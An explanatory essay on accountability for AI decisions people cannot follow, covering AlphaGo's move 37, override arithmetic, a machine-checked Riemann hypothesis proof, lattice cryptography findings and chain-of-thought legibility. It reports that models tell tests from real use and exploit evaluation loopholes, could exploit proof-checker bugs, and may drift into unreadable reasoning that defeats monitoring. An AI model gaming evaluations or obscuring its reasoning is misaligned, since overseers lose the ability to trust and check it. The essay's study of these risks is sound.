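# AI decisions that are correct but that people cannot follow: accountability in security and finance

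## What it means for a decision to be correct, incomprehensible and accountable

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach a correct answer in a way that no person can follow. When a bank or an army acts on such an answer, somebody has chosen to do so, and a court, a regulator or the public may later want to know why. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model works inside, explainable AI researchers try to give users reasons for a particular output, and legal and political scholars study who has to answer for the consequences. "Correct", "incomprehensible" and "accountable" each have several meanings in this work. A move in a board game is a convenient example for separating them, because experts have had ten years to examine it and it harmed nobody.

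### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played the second of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo played black. For the 37th move, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, and players usually reason that doing this too far from the edge gives the opponent too much secure territory between the stones and the edge.

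*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, as saying that Go players learn from a young age to play a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line. He said some of those watching suspected that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had put this one in the wrong spot. According to DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Michael Redmond, an English-language commentator who holds the top professional rank, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move "really took me by surprise".

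The program's own statistics also showed that the move was unusual. AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes these networks as a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which predicts the winner. The policy network had learned first from games between human experts. Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Redmond said the programmers had told him that the move was at the very edge of the search until analysis of the variations made it the first choice. He added that he still did not really understand the mechanics.

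The move came to count as good partly because of what followed on the board. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, written on the day of the game, Anders Kierulf (2016) said that two earlier black moves, 15 and 29, made sense in light of the stone, and that Black ended up with ten points of territory there. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

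AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence for its move than it sounds, because Lee's later mistakes may have decided the game. Redmond thought that Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean commentator, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. A researcher told the University of Toronto after the match that it is generally quite difficult in Go to decide which moves are decisive. KataGo, a separate and very strong Go program, provides a better check. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's analysis recommended making one other exchange of stones first and then playing the same move. KataGo learned by methods much like AlphaGo's, so the two programs could both misjudge the move, but KataGo's analysis does not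 depend on how Lee played afterwards.

### Four senses of "correct"

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. A valid demonstration that move 37 wins would have to cover every reply White could make, through to the end of the game. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and nobody has such a demonstration.

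Whether a claim is true depends on how things are. For example, "Black can force a win after move 37" is either true or false, even though nobody knows which.

A decision can also be the best option, meaning the one with the highest expected value given what the decision-maker knew or could work out in time. Which option is best depends on the goal. AlphaGo's goal was to maximize its probability of winning, whatever the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty points. An observer who judged its moves by points would mark some good ones as errors. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) proposes grading human Go moves one at a time against the choices of a superhuman program, which separates the quality of a decision from who won. The method needs a grader stronger than the player, and there may be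 no such grader for the strongest system in a field.

Last, a decision can have a good outcome. Outcomes also depend on luck and other people's mistakes. A lender who makes a hundred loans, each with a 2% chance of default, should expect about two to fail, and the decisions to make those two were no worse than the other 98. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates keeping to a norm from doing good. An AI assistant may do harm by following a norm of honesty and revealing a friend's secret, or do good by reporting fraud even though this breaks a norm of loyalty to its user.

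People who call move 37 correct mostly mean that it was the best move on the information available, and many of them infer this from Black's win. That inference is poor for a single decision but improves over many, because luck averages out. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that a later version of AlphaGo reached a very high rating in 60 online games against top professionals around the turn of 2017. Such a record is good evidence about the player, but it doesn't establish whether any particular move was sound.

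### Why people cannot follow a system

Several obstacles stood between the commentators and AlphaGo at once, and each has a different remedy.

AlphaGo's play was hard to follow partly because DeepMind had evaluations that the commentators lacked. Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo's evaluation had pointed to victory from the midway point, while professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, the American Go E-Journal reported. In September 2016, the American Go E-Journal (2016) reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* that DeepMind had released some of the program's real-time assessments, with detailed commentary by three professionals, Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and reasoning that an owner withholds may be easy to follow once it is released. In the strict sense, reasoning is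 incomprehensible if a competent person could not follow it in the time available even with full access to it.

People may also fail to follow a decision simply because they lack training. A beginner at Go cannot see the point of most professional moves. AlphaGo's move 102 in the first game clearly surprised Lee, but Redmond had been expecting it and could explain why White needed a move like it. An institution can deal with this problem by finding a better reviewer.

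Reasoning that is too long for anyone to read is a harder problem. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can follow a single line of play from AlphaGo's search, but nobody can read every line. A summary is short enough to read because it leaves out detail, and the missing detail may contain the error. A second program can check every step if the steps follow formal rules, but this method works for little outside mathematics.

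Whether people can follow a decision also depends on how much time they have. Lee had two hours for the whole game and then a few one-minute periods, while the three professionals who wrote the commentary had months. In *Alien Oracles*, Andrew Hill and Blair (2025) use move 37 to argue that commanders will have to act on plans they cannot follow. They hold that the pressures of war make it unrealistic to check a complex explanation before acting on it.

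The deepest obstacle to following an AI system's decision is that the decision may depend on features of the situation for which people have no word or mental picture. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need to coin new words for such features. It cites an encouraging case from chess, in which Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters.

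*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) is more pessimistic. It holds that understanding a move means breaking it into a chain of steps, each small enough for a human mind, and that some strategies have no such chain. People could check that such a strategy succeeds but never understand why. The paper gives move 37 as its definitive example.

Move 37 seems a doubtful example of a decision people cannot follow, because Silver thinks players now find the idea reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used KataGo to grade human play from 1950 to 2021. It found that the quality of decisions was nearly flat for 66 years and rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory. Players may have copied the new patterns without learning the reasons, and the grades cannot rule this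 out because KataGo scores a good move the same whether or not the player understands it. However, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* finds that observing an AI's reasoning processes seems to improve human decisions, which suggests that players learned more than the moves themselves. This later learning does not help a person who has to accept or reject the move under time pressure.

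### What accountability requires

Nguyen and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor must explain and justify what it did to a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or a bank's own board. The forum may ask questions and reach a verdict. A working definition also needs the forum to have the power to impose consequences, such as a fine, a dismissal or the reversal of the decision, because a forum that can only express disapproval has little influence.

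The actor has to be a person or an organisation, because AI systems have no legal personhood. Nguyen and colleagues list further complications, including the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a system's design and use that it is hard to say whose decision the output was. There is a separate dispute, over what philosophers call the responsibility gap, about whether it is fair to hold a person responsible for approving a decision they could not follow.

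Some steps in this relationship do not require an explanation of the machine's reasoning. To report what happened, the actor needs records of which version of the system ran, on what inputs, and who approved the output and when. A forum that judges only by results needs to know those results but not how the machine reached them. Consequences can also follow without an explanation, as when a law makes a manufacturer pay for the damage its product causes even if no one establishes how the fault arose.

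The demand for an explanation arises when the actor justifies a decision and answers questions about it, and even then the actor may have to justify either the system's choice or their own reliance on the system. Justifying the choice requires an account of the system's reasoning, while justifying the reliance requires test results, a record in similar cases and some knowledge of where the system fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium for bipolar disorder cannot say exactly how the drug works but can still defend the prescription with evidence from clinical trials. The weakness of that defence is that it covers the average case, while forums usually meet because somebody believes they were wronged in a particular case.

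An actor could give the forum an explanation that the system has written of its own decision. Nguyen and colleagues think such texts are useful evidence even when produced after the fact, because a forum cannot observe anyone's inner processes and has always judged the account an actor offers. Hill and Blair object that a plausible story may bear little resemblance to the computation and so produce misplaced confidence. The comparison with people is fair up to a point, since officials also rationalise. But if the text has no connection with what produced the output, the forum cannot use it to predict what the system will do next time, and forums often ask for explanations in order to prevent a repeat.

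### When a reviewer should overrule the machine

Nobody had to justify the moves in AlphaGo's match in Seoul. The rules required only that each move be legal, and Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member, placed the stones where AlphaGo chose. If Huang had been able to veto moves and had asked the professionals in the commentary room for advice, they might well have told him to veto move 37.

A numerical example shows the drawback of a general policy of this kind. Suppose a machine and a human reviewer each choose between two options, one of which is right. The machine is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, and their errors are independent. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of each of the four possible cases.

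| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| **Machine wrong** | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 |

With only two options, the machine and the reviewer disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23 of cases. The machine is right in 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%, of these disagreements. If the reviewer overrides the machine every time they disagree, the final decision is always the reviewer's, and accuracy falls from the machine's 95% to the reviewer's 80%.

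The result does not depend on assuming that the machine's and the reviewer's errors are independent. Even if the reviewer were right every time the machine was wrong, the machine alone would be right in 20% of cases and the reviewer alone in 5%, so the machine would still be right in 80% of disagreements. If both tend to fail on the same hard cases, which seems likelier, the reviewer would be right in a smaller share of disagreements than the table shows.

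An override helps only if something identifies the 4% of cases in which only the reviewer is right. Identifying them perfectly would raise accuracy from 95% to 99%. Suppose instead that a warning sign appears in half of those cases, but also in a tenth of the 19% in which only the machine is right. Overriding the machine whenever the sign appears would gain 2 percentage points and lose 1.9. If the false alarms doubled, accuracy would fall to 93.2%. To break even, the sign must be 4.75 times as likely to appear when only the reviewer is right as when only the machine is.

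A fact that the machine did not have, such as a broken sensor or a document missing from the file, may be a better sign that its decision is wrong than a person's surprise. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the experts and holds up well. In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered Lee's brilliant move 78 with a mistake, and Lee won. In the fifth, AlphaGo's move 48 looked to Redmond like a similar mistake, but according to Google's summary of the game, an early move of this sort might have been creative and effective.

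The calculation changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If the machine proposes something irreversible and an override only means waiting, then, with the same proportions, vetoing at every disagreement is worthwhile once a wrongful action does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a wrongful delay. Disagreement is also useful as an alarm. The machine is wrong in about 17% of the cases where the reviewer disagrees and in 1.3% of those where the reviewer agrees, so a second look at the disputed 23% would cover four-fifths of its errors.

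All of this assumes that the 95% accuracy figure is known. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because general-purpose models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the machine's accuracy in service fell below 80%, always overriding it would be the better policy, but no single case would reveal the change. A reviewer who understands the arithmetic may also stop checking the machine's decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. If the reviewer does stop checking, their signature adds nothing to accuracy.

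### Why security and finance are harder than Go

A game of Go ends within hours with a result that nobody disputes, and stronger programs can grade every move afterwards. Decisions in security and finance are much harder to check. A lender who refuses an applicant, for example, never learns whether that person would have repaid. A single error can also do far more damage than in Go. A mistaken strike kills people, and the failure of a large bank spreads losses to others, so a good average record offers little reassurance.

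Faster decisions leave people less time to review them. Automated trading systems place orders in fractions of a second, and Hill and Blair expect that human overseers will be unable to keep up with events in AI-enabled warfare. They also point out that a commander who rejects recommendations that seem baffling risks losing to an opponent who accepts them. An investment fund with faster rivals faces much the same risk.

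Opponents can also learn how a system behaves and adapt to it. After the fourth game in Seoul, the Korean commentator Song Taegon thought that Lee had begun to read AlphaGo better. Fraudsters, rival traders and enemy forces adapt too, so a system that was 95% accurate against last year's opponents may be less accurate against this year's. Having opponents also gives institutions a good reason to keep their methods secret, which makes reasoning that was already hard to follow hard to obtain as well.

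American lenders must by law tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. A record of being right 95% of the time satisfies neither duty, because each concerns the particular applicant or target.

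## Computer-checked proofs: the Riemann hypothesis and the security of encryption

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to confirm that a machine is right without following its reasoning, because a second program can check each step of a proof. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, because a program had checked it, before any of them understood it. Ten days later, cryptographers and government agencies had to decide what another set of machine-checked proofs meant for encryption that much of the web uses.

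### A proof without a paper

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated a hypothesis about the zeta function, which takes a complex number as its input. The inputs at which the function equals zero carry information about how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part of the input is ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is about as accurate as it could be. Maier adds that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong.

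On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions, called Dirichlet L-functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises press reports that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of a paper he published 175,187 files of code, about 17 million lines, in a language called Lean. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need about 16 years to read them. Alpöge said he was releasing the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

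### How a proof checker works

A formal proof includes every step, even those that journal proofs leave for an expert to fill in. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people use software for it. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is now the most popular such program among mathematicians.

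An author, human or AI, first writes the theorem as a formal statement, in which every symbol has an exact definition. The author then writes a proof, and Lean tests whether it proves that statement. Here is a theorem with its proof, in two lines:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It takes any two propositions, p and q, and a proof h that both are true ("p ∧ q" means "p and q"). The conclusion to be proved, "q and p", comes after the last colon on the line. The second line is the proof. The second part of h, h.2, proves q, and the first part, h.1, proves p. The angle brackets join these into a proof of "q and p". Lean compares each part with the rule that allows it. If the two parts were in the opposite order, Lean would reject the file, because a proof of p would stand where the statement requires a proof of q.

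Long proofs use the same kind of steps and can cite theorems that others have already proved. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 such theorems, according to Hales.

A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof in full. It therefore doesn't matter if the much larger programs that help authors write proofs have bugs, or if an AI model found the proof by guesswork. A reader doesn't need to trust Claude or understand its chain of thought, the text that a language model writes as working before it answers.

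The reader still has to trust the kernel. Lean's kernel has had at least one "soundness bug", a fault that could let a false proof through. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses this worry on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Sceptics point out that AI models exploit loopholes in the tests they face. A model that searches for anything the checker will accept could find a bug in the checker without anybody intending it. The usual protection is to check the proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, because a false proof would then pass only if every kernel had a fault that let it through.

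### Certifying 17 million lines in a day

Buzzard's post, which appeared eight days before Alpöge's release, lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not an altered one, and whether the proof is valid or relies on a bug in the kernel.

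On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof met all four criteria. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's files exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several other checkers then accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy that could not run as a program, in case the original files contained malicious code.

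Anyone with enough computing power could repeat this check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo, with scripts for others to use. All 175,187 files compiled. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the final theorems depend and found no errors.

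Rubinstein also listed the axioms behind the proof, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. This matters because authors can add their own axioms. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the file would compile. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics in Lean routinely uses.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it the next day. At the reading speed assumed above, reading it would take 26 days instead of 16 years. Much of the original's length therefore came from how Claude had written the argument.

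### What people still have to read

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like this theorem but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The statement compiles, but it is false because the equation holds when a, b and c are all 0.

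A misstated theorem is dangerous when it is true but weaker than the intended one, because its proof passes every mechanical check. A false misstatement does little damage, because nobody can prove it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard counts around 38 theorems, of the 290 that came with code, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

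For the Riemann hypothesis, a person has about twenty lines to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Mathlib's statement is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there, about −0.977. The mathematician David Loeffler's first formal version did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the gap. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

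Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported their formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed. This is good evidence that nobody adjusted the statement to suit the proof. But the statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with Alpöge's release, so they needed a fresh reading.

The statement is short only because Mathlib already contains a carefully checked definition of zeta. Checking the statements of other theorems takes far more reading. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He considers the proof itself the best evidence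 that the statement is right, presumably because an error in the catalogue would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

### How far mathematicians understand the proof

The day Alpöge released the proof, Terence Tao ranked it last of three new AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians understood them (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The Riemann proof seemed to draw on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theory that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. Tao expected that mathematicians would need some time to understand it, but noted that there was at least a human author to ask. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

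*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) divides the argument into 14 components. It describes the proof as one hard estimate about prime numbers, followed by two transformations that mathematicians understand well. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality. The guide does not prove this inequality but reduces it to thirteen further hypotheses. People can therefore describe the proof's overall structure, but they still rely on the machine check for its hardest part.

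On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and it was received very differently. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, Torres reports, several readers had told Vakil of problems that AI models had helped them find. The draft was far more readable than Alpöge's files, but that had not settled whether it was correct.

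"Correct" here means logically valid, and also true for anyone who accepts the axioms. A mathematician who relies on the theorem can cite the checks as justification and rerun them if challenged. The Lean and Mathlib communities publicly endorse the certificate, so they would be accountable for an error in it. None of this requires explaining why the theorem is true. Mathematicians want an explanation for other reasons, mainly so they can use the new ideas on other problems.

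### What the lattice proofs establish

Governments are replacing older encryption systems such as RSA because a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised two main replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for signing data. Their security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

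On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattices. An internal version of Claude found the results, and the proofs are in Lean. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. One paper presents a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, the kind that both standards use. The other three strengthen the case for systems that use unstructured lattices, which are slower but may give attackers less structure to exploit.

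The theorem about structured lattices is asymptotic, which means it describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. The computation grows roughly as n^(c·log n), where n measures the size of each structured component and c is a constant. This is much slower than cryptographers had believed possible, but the growth rate alone doesn't determine how much computation is needed at any particular size.

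An invented example shows why. The standards use n = 256, so if the logarithm is to base 2, log n is 8 and the number of steps is 256^(8c), or 2^(64c). The same asymptotic theorem would be true whether c were 1 or 16. With c = 1 there would be 2^64 steps, which large computing centres can manage on ordinary machines, but with c = 16 there would be 2^1024, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

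### What the experts had to judge

People had to work out how much computation the attack would need against real systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its view on the same day. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The best attacks already known need vastly less computation, and even those are far from feasible. The panel also noted that the theorem concerns what happens as n grows, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components.

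CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. Unlike the theorem, the estimate has not been verified by a proof checker. This matters much less because the margin is so large that the attack would be impractical even if the estimate were very wrong.

The panel thought it reasonable to expect the attack to improve soon, but could not tell whether the improvements would make real systems easier to break. Lean cannot help here, because proving that one attack exists does not rule out a better one. Anthropic also said that it had found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, but the value of that report depends on how hard the company looked. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each.

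Martin reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared the formal statements in Lean with the results described in the lattice papers. But experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance. In a 2026 paper that Torres cites, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result about fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. Until people make the comparison for the lattice papers, a cryptographer who relies on the written version is relying partly on an AI model's reading of it.

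Those who gave advice agreed that the standards remained secure but differed on what to do next. CIRG recommended that organisations continue the move to post-quantum encryption, because delay would leave them with older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining systems with different mathematical foundations, and making individual systems easy to replace.

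In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan advised organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now. Ryan considered the new attack a smaller risk than the mistakes that a hurried change of keys or methods could introduce. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its existing deadlines and suggested a measured approach for most users, according to Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026).

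On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, but it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, starting with high-risk systems. The lattice papers were one reason. Another was that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, which three US agencies had announced a day earlier, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The companies have not published those discoveries, so outsiders cannot check them.

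The theorem alone could not have settled these differences. Each adviser had to weigh the risk of a better attack against the cost and danger of changing working systems. An agency that approves a standard is accountable for that judgement, and it may take decades to find out whether it was right. Attackers can record encrypted data today and wait for a way to read it.

### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

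Every check described so far depends on the checker never accepting a false proof. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they never do, but that proof assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

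Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use similar reasoning to prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once, as they define these terms. In their setting, a system either answers a question or abstains. It is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. A group of people *trusts* it if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. It is a *human-level reasoning* system if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

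The proof uses the task of deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop. Call the AI system A, and suppose for simplicity that it always responds and uses no randomness. Let G be a program that queries A about whether G itself stops. G then runs forever if A answers yes, and stops at once if A answers no or abstains.

If A answers yes, then G runs forever and the answer is false, which cannot happen if A is accurate. So A does not answer yes, and therefore G stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude that G stops, but A cannot give that answer without making it false, so a person can solve a problem that A cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to respond, and to two other tasks, planning and finding routes through networks.

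The theorem does not show that people reason better than machines. A could outperform everyone on every problem of practical interest and still fail on G, which was written only to make A fail. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could work out that G stops, and a similar program that consulted a person could make that person fail. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's much-disputed argument that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can prove. Their result depends on people's trust in A, and if that trust is misplaced, the human "proof" that G stops may be wrong too.

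The main theorem counts a system as accurate only if it never gives a false answer, so even one in a million disqualifies it. Most systems that banks and armies use make some errors, so the theorem does not apply to them. However, Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities, which must meet the requirement that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

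The theorem rules out a machine that never errs, that people are entitled to assume never errs, and that can settle every question people can settle. A designer has to give up one of these three properties. Lean lacks the third, since it accepts only statements that come with a valid proof and leaves every other question open, including some that people can answer. Leaving a question open in mathematics does little harm beyond delay, but a lender that never answers an application has in effect refused the loan.

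## Language models whose written reasoning cannot be read or relied on

Most questions people ask a language model don't come with a formal statement that a proof checker can test, so a reviewer who wants to know whether an answer is right is more likely to read the model's chain of thought. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out long reasoning before they answer. A reviewer can rely on this reasoning to explain the answer only if it is readable and reflects what actually produced the answer, and either condition can fail without the other.

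### Why rewarding the answer lets the working drift

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct ones. Nobody grades the working. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse this mathematically. For a question x with right answer y, the expected reward is the probability that the model answers y:

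π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The sum runs over every possible piece of working, z. Each term multiplies the chance that the model writes z by the chance that it then gives the right answer. Suppose a model can solve a problem in either plain English or a private jumble of words, and is right 90% of the time both ways. Its expected reward is 0.9 however often it uses each, so the reward does nothing to keep it writing English.

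Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model to imitate example texts, including their written reasoning. Sullivan and Koller prove that imitation limits how far a model's language can drift from human language, while rewarding only the answer sets no such limit. The proof shows only that this drift is possible.

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school maths problems, using each method in turn. To measure readability, they gave other models part of the working, without the question, and had them guess the answer. The Llama and Gemma models' working was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve most of the problems, while the other two had to discover new methods. If they are right, the loss of readability will be greatest on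 problems at the limit of what models can do, where people most need help checking. However, the evidence comes from one set of problems and three models far smaller than commercial ones.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without losing performance. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the working. Suppose people get a certain question wrong 1% of the time. If a model wrote working exactly as people do but made this mistake less and less often, its measured drift would grow without limit, even though every word stayed readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that if a model wrote human-like working and then gave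 the right answer to a problem people usually get wrong, its words would have to mean something different from what people mean by them. That is a fair point about very hard problems, but it does not apply to a model that only makes fewer slips.

There is some practical evidence that making a model's written reasoning easier to read can reduce its performance. Sullivan and Koller note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek penalised a model for mixing English and Chinese in its written reasoning, the text became more readable but performance fell.

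### How much of the working is unreadable

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models, using the AI model GPT-4o to grade how hard each chain of thought was to read. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. Illegibility rose with the difficulty of the question, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way. When Jose cut the reasoning off where it fell below a threshold of legibility, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the models were getting some use from the unreadable text.

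Part of this result came from a faulty set-up. R1 is an open model, so many companies host copies of it, and Jose had used a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, but used a host called Novita. The average illegibility score was about 2.30, against 4.30 in Jose's paper. These are the blogger's figures for both runs:

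| Host of R1 | Average illegibility | Scores of 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Jose's paper gives a higher share of very illegible text, 29.4%, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the published files. Both hosts seem to have used the same compressed number format, so compression probably does not explain the difference. Since Novita's copy was also more accurate, Targon's was probably faulty. Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. Sullivan and Koller still cite Jose's findings without mentioning the rerun.

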